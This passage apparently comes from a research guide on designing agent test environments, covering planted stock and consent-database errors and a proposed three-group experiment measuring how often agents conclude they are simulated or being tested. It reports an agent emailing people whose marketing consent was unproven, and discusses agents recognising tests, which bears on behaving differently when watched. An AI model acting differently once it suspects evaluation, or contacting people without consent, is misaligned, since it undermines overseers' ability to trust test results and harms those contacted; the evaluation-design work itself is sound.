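The wrong record should also have realistic consequences. If C had ordered 48 cans at $2.50 each at 11:05, the shop's website would have accepted the order because its record showed 50. The shop would then have found only 47 cans to send and refunded $2.50 of the $120. If the website had used the true count of 47, it would have rejected an order that its own stock page showed it could fill.

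A recorded cause also keeps the environment testable. After each run, a program can subtract the unposted damage from the displayed stock and compare the result with the ledger. If the record showed 51 at 11:00, the program would report an error, because the known damage explains a difference of only three. If the author had added a random error of up to three cans to each count, a bug that lost three cans could have passed the test.

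To compare models fairly, the author should plan the discrepancies before any runs and give every model the same ones at the same simulated times. The author should not aim for one retailer's 65% in every environment. A vending machine with eight products needs far fewer errors than a department store, and adding more just to improve a realism win rate would waste the agents' time.

### Planted errors and accidental ones

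The environment in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* contained both kinds of error. The study tested whether an agent at a simulated investment firm would email only clients who had agreed to marketing. The database of 415 contacts had deliberate flaws. For example, some records showed consent without a date, and 15 duplicates had conflicting details for the same email address.

These planted errors measurably affected the results. Even without pressure to contact more people, the agent emailed one to five people per run whose eligibility the firm could not prove, about 10% of all recipients. Because these people had conflicting duplicate records, the study attributed the breaches to the data and not to the agent. It then reported how many breaches the agent's own choices added to this baseline.

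The accidental errors were in the tools. Besides the ignored field names and identical portfolio figures described earlier, there were two other faults:

- When an agent used query syntax that the database did not recognise, it received an empty list instead of an error message. It could conclude that no such clients existed.
- The database returned contacts in the order of their creation, with the most suitable ones first. An agent that widened its search still received only the 50 most suitable contacts, so it could not reach the people it was not supposed to email.

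The second of these made the agent look safer than it was. No test failed because of it, and the researcher found it only by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent. After discarding the 51 runs, the researcher added a script that performed 15 checks before every new run.

A wrong result with no recorded cause is harmful even if it looks plausible to the agent. A researcher could separate the effect of a duplicate record from the agent's behaviour, but could not find out what the agent would have done with contacts it never saw.

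### An experiment with three groups

The three-group experiment suggested earlier for the shared account would also work with stock. Two agents would prepare a stock report and therefore have to compare the record with the shelf:

| Group | Stock record | Shelf count | Entry in the stockroom log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 47 | 47 | Someone cleaned the fridge |
| Explained error | 50 | 47 | Three cans damaged, not yet posted |
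| Unexplained error | 50 | 47 | Someone cleaned the fridge |

The cleaning entry gives every group a log of the same length, so an extra entry can't cause the difference. Researchers would assign runs to the three groups at random and use the same prompts, clock and messages in each.

Researchers would then count the runs in which an agent states that the environment is simulated and, separately, the runs in which it states that someone is testing it. They could also ask the agents directly, in a copy of the run so that the question can't affect the original. They should ask at the same point in every run, because when Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 a question after every turn, it called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

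Measuring behaviour requires more care, because an agent that finds three cans missing may sensibly order more without suspecting anything. The researchers should choose an action that has nothing to do with stock, such as whether the agent repays a customer it has overcharged. They could interpret the suspicion rates like this:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Highest with an unexplained error, and equal in the other two groups | The missing explanation causes suspicion |
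| Higher in both error groups than with no error | Any mismatch causes suspicion |
| Highest with no error | Perfect agreement looks artificial |
| About the same in all groups | An error of this size has little effect |

If suspicion rose from 10% of runs to 20%, researchers would need about 200 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 runs in each group. They should count each run once, even if both agents become suspicious, because one may have persuaded the other.

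An agent that never compares the two figures can't react to the difference. If agents compared them in only 30% of runs, and suspicion rose by 20 percentage points in those runs, the overall rise would be 6 points. Researchers should report how often agents noticed the difference, but still compare all runs with the discrepancy to all runs without it. Comparing only the runs where agents noticed could mislead, because agents that check figures carefully may be more suspicious to begin with.

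The effect of an accounting error would be clearer in a model that rarely says its tool results are fabricated. GPT-6 Astra said this in most of AISI's runs, which would leave little room for an error to raise the rate.

Researchers could then compare this effect with the effect of the missing $75 in the shared account. Agents may expect shops to miscount cans but banks to be exact. If so, an unexplained difference in money would make them more suspicious than one in stock.
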